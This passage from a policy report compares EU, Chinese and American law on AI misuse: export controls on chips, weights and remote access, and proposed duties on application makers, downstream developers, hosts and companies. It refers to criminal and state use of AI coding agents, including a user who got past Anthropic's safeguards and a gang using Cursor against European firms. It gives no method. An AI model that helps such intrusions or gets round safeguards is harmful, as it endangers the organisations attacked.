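Neither law would have made much difference to the man in the OALABS case. The AI Act does not class Claude Code as high-risk when people use it for programming, and it doesn't require Anthropic, the maker, to check who an ordinary user is. Anthropic must assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks if its model has systemic risk. But it already had safeguards, which the man got past, and the duty matters more for a supplier that would otherwise do less.

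The Act required even less of Cursor when the Aur0ra gang used it against companies in Belgium and Germany. As the provider of an ordinary coding assistant, Cursor had no duty to look for hackers among its customers. The Act can apply to users abroad when they use a system's output in the EU, so the gang might technically have been a deployer, with a main duty to support its members' understanding of AI.

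The seller of Xanthorox would count as a provider if he had customers in the EU, but a regulator would have to find him first. If the police found him, they could probably use stronger criminal laws. Developers of free platforms such as Cairn are easier to find, but the open-source exemption probably protects them. Foreign intelligence services are beyond the reach of European fines, and China's rules don't restrain the Chinese state's own hackers.

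The duty to protect model weights is more promising. It falls on large companies that regulators can inspect, and it can stop a thief whose identity is unknown. But it applies only to models with systemic risk and can't help once a developer has published the weights.

Article 14 of China's Interim Measures requires a company that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity to restrict or end that person's access, keep records and report to the authorities. The AI Act does not impose this duty on ordinary systems. If DeepSeek had noticed the attack on the South Korean banks in its own traffic, it would have had to take these steps. But if the attacker used a reseller, as seems likely, DeepSeek could have closed only the reseller's account. Reporting to the Chinese authorities is also unlikely to deter an attacker who works for them.

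In Europe, the ban on non-consensual intimate imagery comes closest to making an application's provider responsible for its users' crimes. It works partly because a filter can detect nudity, whereas it cannot easily tell an illegal network scan from an authorised one. Consent matters in both cases. The European Parliament and Council of the EU expect a system designed to make intimate images to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent, but the AI Act does not require a penetration-testing agent to obtain proof that the target's owner has agreed.

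## American export policy and proposals for duties on applications

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act or China's rules on AI services. Its main legal tool against foreign adversaries is export control, under which a company needs a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. This works best for chips, which have to cross a border, but a customer abroad can use an application and receive only its output.

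### Chips, weights and hacking software

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which of these exports need a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS has expanded its controls on advanced chips since October 2022 to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power they need for frontier models.

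In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to models. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule's text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed it, including the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

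Enforcing the control on weights would have done little about the attacks and surveillance described so far, because a customer who sends requests to Claude does not receive its weights, and the rule exempted open-weight models. The control could have mattered more if a supplier wanted to put its best closed model in a foreign data centre, where a thief or a government might copy it.

Since 2022, BIS has also controlled some hacking software. A company may need a licence to export a program designed to create, deliver or control "intrusion software", which roughly means code that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. BIS allows many exports for ordinary security work, with tighter conditions for some governments. The export rules do not cover code that its author has published for anyone to download, so an American who posts a free penetration-testing platform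 on GitHub needs no licence. A company that sells a closed one to a foreign intelligence service might need one. A general coding assistant probably falls outside the control too, because its maker did not design it to break into computers.

Ordinary use of a hosted product has not needed a licence either. BIS long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Cloud companies have relied on that view for nearly twenty years, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) points out. A chatbot's subscriber has even less control over the chips than someone who rents them. An engineer in Shanghai who uses Claude through a relay breaks Anthropic's terms, but probably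 no American export rule. (Sanctions are separate, and can forbid American companies to serve particular people, businesses or countries.)

### Renting chips in another country

Chinese companies found that they could rent computing time on controlled chips abroad instead of importing them. Since October 2023, suppliers had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but the rule did not state whether this included renting computing time to such a company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there could rent them to Chinese customers.

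The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts serving these companies later must get a licence itself. One that already serves them has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to do so.

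The rule exempts computing power for systems that only recommend products or content, but not for systems that generate new content. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal.

The threshold for a significant amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. About 760 H100s therefore reach the threshold. TechCrunch gives a figure of 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats.

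WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. It is low for training, since 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's compute threshold. But on the more favourable assumptions used earlier for a thousand chips, the same 750 chips could run about 20,000 agents.

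Separate agents can also run almost anywhere, whereas a large training run is hard to split between unconnected sites because its chips have to exchange data constantly. BIS adds up the computing power that companies from the listed countries receive at one data centre, or at several that share their work over a network.

The rule may still affect some applications. Holland & Knight reads it as covering a data centre whose customer isn't Chinese but provides models to a Chinese company, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives a similar reading. If a Singaporean agent platform rented chips in Malaysia and served Chinese businesses, the computing power it used for them could count towards the threshold. However, the licence is for the chips, so the platform's users wouldn't need permission.

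### An uncertain legal basis

It is unclear whether BIS has the authority to regulate all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate remote access directly. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law before acting. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule in mid-November.

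The bill could reach further than the rule, which presumably does not cover a Chinese company that rents a chip in an American data centre, because the chip is not exported. In early December, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach the bill and other chip proposals to the annual military bill. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

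Another of these proposals, the Chip Security Act, would make chipmakers track the location of advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology even without such a law.

BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already applied when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's assertions about earlier data centres contestable. According to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies. That limit alone would not satisfy the new rule, because in a data centre with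 10,000 H100s it would allow Chinese companies to rent 5,000, more than six times the threshold.

### What cloud companies must learn about their customers

The new rule makes customer checks a condition of buying the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers must obtain records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, Holland & Knight expects BIS to presume that the supplier knows about a prohibited use.

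These checks concern who owns a customer, not what the customer does. They could expose a Chinese laboratory renting thousands of chips through a subsidiary, but would do little about a ransomware gang renting ten through a front company in Cyprus. Even if someone discovered who owned the company, the gang's use would be far below the threshold.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed broader checks that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large models. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. The proposal covered companies that rent out computing power, so it would not have required the developer of a wrapper to check its chatbot's users.

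### The American AI Exports Program

The Commerce Department restricts chip exports through BIS, but it also promotes American AI abroad. In July 2025, President Trump ordered it to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages that include chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures, and applications in areas such as software engineering, health care or farming. Packages the government selects get priority for support such as loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help. They must also comply with export controls and outbound investment rules.

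The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, set out the main argument for such exports, which is that other countries want AI and will turn to America's rivals if American companies don't supply it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents promotion and control as compatible, since promotion is for legitimate commercial use and control is for protecting sensitive technology.

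There is also a security argument for promoting hosted products in particular. A bank in Jakarta will probably use AI whether or not an American company supplies it. If the bank subscribes to an American product, the supplier can look for misuse and close accounts, which no supplier can do if the bank runs a downloaded Chinese model.

The security argument is weaker when the customer runs the complete package in its own data centre. The supplier may see few of the requests, and a later government could repurpose the system for surveillance, much as Mali's intelligence service could keep using the platform that Claude had helped to build. Whether an exported application makes misuse easier to stop therefore depends largely on who operates it, and less on whether it is American.

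### Regulating uses or regulating models

American export controls target adversaries abroad and mostly restrict their access to hardware. Proposals for duties on applications at home belong to an older dispute over whether AI law should regulate models or their uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes this dispute as central to frontier AI policy.

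Supporters of regulating uses argue that harm depends on what someone does with a model. The same model can explain a patient's blood test or write a phishing email to that patient, and the law already treats medical advice and fraud differently. Rules on uses also leave developers free to experiment. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, adds that governments are already regulating the use of AI within their own countries but would find it hard to regulate the development of more capable systems, partly because they can't easily verify what developers elsewhere are doing.

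The case for regulating models is strongest for harms too large to punish afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. Regulating models also makes sense where there are only a few companies to supervise. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that training computation is an attractive trigger for regulation because it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to measure, and because a high threshold exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could see advances coming, on the assumption that they can track the chips and energy a large training run requires.

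Agents are hard to regulate through laws on either uses or models, and they pose similar problems for the EU's AI Act. One agent can have many uses, which makes it difficult to apply a law that has to identify the use. Laws on models depend on testing before release, when nobody knows which tools a model will get or how much computation other companies will use to run it.

Ansari found that the European threshold, a revoked American one and Britain's emerging code of practice all leave out the computation used to run a model. He suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one system might take only 10²⁴ in another that runs its model many times. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and a hundredfold reduction may not be possible for every task.

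Both approaches still apply to agents. Prosecutors can still charge someone who breaks into a bank, whatever software they used, and a better model usually makes a better agent. But more companies now stand between the model and the person using it, and some of them can see or stop things that the model's maker can't. The main proposals differ over which of these companies should have duties.

### Products that do far more than their model

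Goemans and colleagues propose giving some responsibility to companies whose products are much more capable than the underlying models. They have in mind coding assistants and general-purpose agents, particularly those for programming, AI research or cybersecurity. These companies would test their products for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards, as model suppliers do now. Suppliers would help by explaining what their own tests covered. Most products would create no new duties for their makers, because most add little to the underlying model.

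The proposal has no numerical trigger, and a simple one could cover the wrong products. Suppose a law covered any product that scored at least 20 percentage points above its base model on a hacking test. It would cover a scaffold that raised a weak open-weight model from 10% to 35%, but not a plain wrapper that let anyone use a frontier model scoring 80%. A threshold based on the product's own score would fix this, but might also cover a homework helper running on the same frontier model.

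Goemans and colleagues say little about enforcement. They note that product liability, consumer protection and data protection law often already apply. They also discuss registration or authorisation for some companies, but admit that the relevant ones would be hard to find among so many. The duty would fit Cursor well, but not ARTEX, because its author had no control over the people who ran it.

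They would also change how suppliers test their models. A supplier could measure what someone with a given budget could get from the model in a given time, instead of the highest score it could ever reach. A supplier who tested what a gang could do with $5,000 and a month would learn more about the attackers in the Cairn case than one who asked each test question once. But no supplier can try every scaffold its customers might build.

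### Direct and indirect duties on downstream developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers companies that modify someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it. These companies can add dangerous capabilities or remove safeguards, which may make rules that apply only to the original developer ineffective.

A government could regulate these companies directly, with duties that begin when a modification adds enough risk. A regulator would then have to inspect the companies. The main objection is that there are many different kinds of these companies and their number is growing, so broad rules would be hard to enforce and could burden thousands of harmless businesses. One appendix to the paper sets out criteria for covering only some of the companies. Another compares AI with other industries, including aviation, where authorities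 certify modifications to aircraft.

The indirect method puts the duty on the original developer, who might restrict fine-tuning or check who is doing it. Williams and colleagues prefer to start with voluntary guidance and duties of this kind, adding direct regulation only if it proves necessary. That order makes sense for models behind an API, where the supplier controls the fine-tuning and can refuse a customer, but it works much less well for downloaded weights.

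Contracts with downstream developers are also a weak substitute for control over the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) came with an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the researchers did not count it because the models' documentation and licences don't mention it. Counting the Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, would raise the share to about 40%.

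Even a published policy may not bind anyone. About 61% of the models had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0, which give users broad rights and leave little room for banning particular uses. Chae and colleagues also note that American courts have often declined to enforce terms that a website merely links to. They recommend standard policies and licences written for open-weight models. These could help a developer sue an identifiable company, but would have little effect on a criminal who downloads a model anonymously.

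### Checks and records where models run

Models need hardware to run on, so another proposal would require cloud companies and other hosts to check their customers and keep records. Researchers first suggested this for training, where a customer rents many chips for a long time. Ansari argues that the same duties could apply to running models, but that nobody has worked out how. A host may receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software, and can't check each one as closely as it would a contract for a data centre.

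It is also unsettled what should make a host look more closely. Goemans and colleagues describe three possible signals, which they think are most useful in combination: the customer's identity, the content of the work, and unusual patterns of computation. For example, if software flagged a request as possibly dangerous and the customer's use of computation also jumped, the host could examine selected records, unless the activity fitted the known business of a verified customer. A regulator could enforce such a duty by auditing hosts and fining those that kept no records.

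The main objection is privacy, as it is for monitoring by model suppliers. A host that rents bare chips may also be unable to read the requests. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable, even with technology that protects confidential data.

Attacks may also be too small to notice. The Cairn attacker used an estimated $5,000 of tokens, which would not stand out from the usage of a cloud company's business customers. If UNC6508 ran its model in its victims' cloud accounts, as Google suspects, a cloud company checking the account holder would have found a genuine customer.

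Ansari's ratings are more encouraging about the technology than about the outcome, because "currently deployable" means that a major provider sells the underlying technology, not that a working system of supervision exists. A second person re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed with him on five, which is a small but useful check. Customer records seem most likely to help against criminals who use ordinary cloud companies and least likely against states that own their data centres.

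### Duties on the developing company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want laws on frontier AI to cover large developers as companies, instead of covering particular models or uses, the two options in the older dispute. Coverage could depend on something like annual spending on AI research and development, which does not change each time a company releases a model. A covered company might have to publish its safety policies, protect its model weights and submit to outside inspection.

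Company-wide duties could cover matters outside any single model, such as how staff handle a warning or who reviews a new agent before release. They would apply to Anthropic's work on Claude Code as well as to Claude. Goemans and colleagues suggest, for example, that a company's own rules could require a review when a new scaffold gives a model unexpected abilities.

The same trigger would miss a small company with a dangerous product. Butterfly Effect raised $75 million for Manus in 2025, far less than a frontier laboratory spends in a year. Cursor might also have been exempt while it was independent, then covered once SpaceX bought it, even though its product and users had not changed. A lower threshold would cover more such companies, but they would have to pay for compliance staff, which established laboratories can more easily afford. Rules for companies can also become a paperwork exercise,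 and they do little about open-weight models.

One way to enforce such duties is through a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. An article in Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect that the industry would either capture such a body or be stifled by its rules. The article argues that careful design could limit both dangers, but the proposals so far give few details about the institution.

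### Liability for what customers do

Liability rules don't require anyone to approve a product in advance. Someone who is harmed can sue the model's supplier or the application's maker, and a court decides whether the company should pay. The threat of a lawsuit might give both companies a reason to add safeguards, but it might also lead them to turn away small customers whose business they don't understand.

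*Liability for Misuse of Models* discusses a proposal by Dean Ball, who favours regulating companies, to protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models if the developers meet safety standards. The federal government would license private organisations to set the standards, and each developer could choose which organisation's standards to meet. Developers would gain predictability, and the government would not have to write every technical rule itself.

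The drawback is that victims could lose a claim they would otherwise have had. Competition between the private organisations might also weaken their standards, since developers would choose, and presumably pay, the organisations that judge them. The government could withdraw a lax organisation's licence, but it would need enough expertise to recognise that the standards were lax.

Proving that an AI product caused the harm would be hard with or without such protection. A German company attacked by the Aur0ra gang probably can't collect damages from the gang, so it might sue Cursor or Anthropic. It could use the recovered logs to show that Cursor's agent had helped. But a court might also ask whether the gang would have broken in without the agent, and Gambit's estimate of the time the agent saved suggests that the gang often would have, only later.
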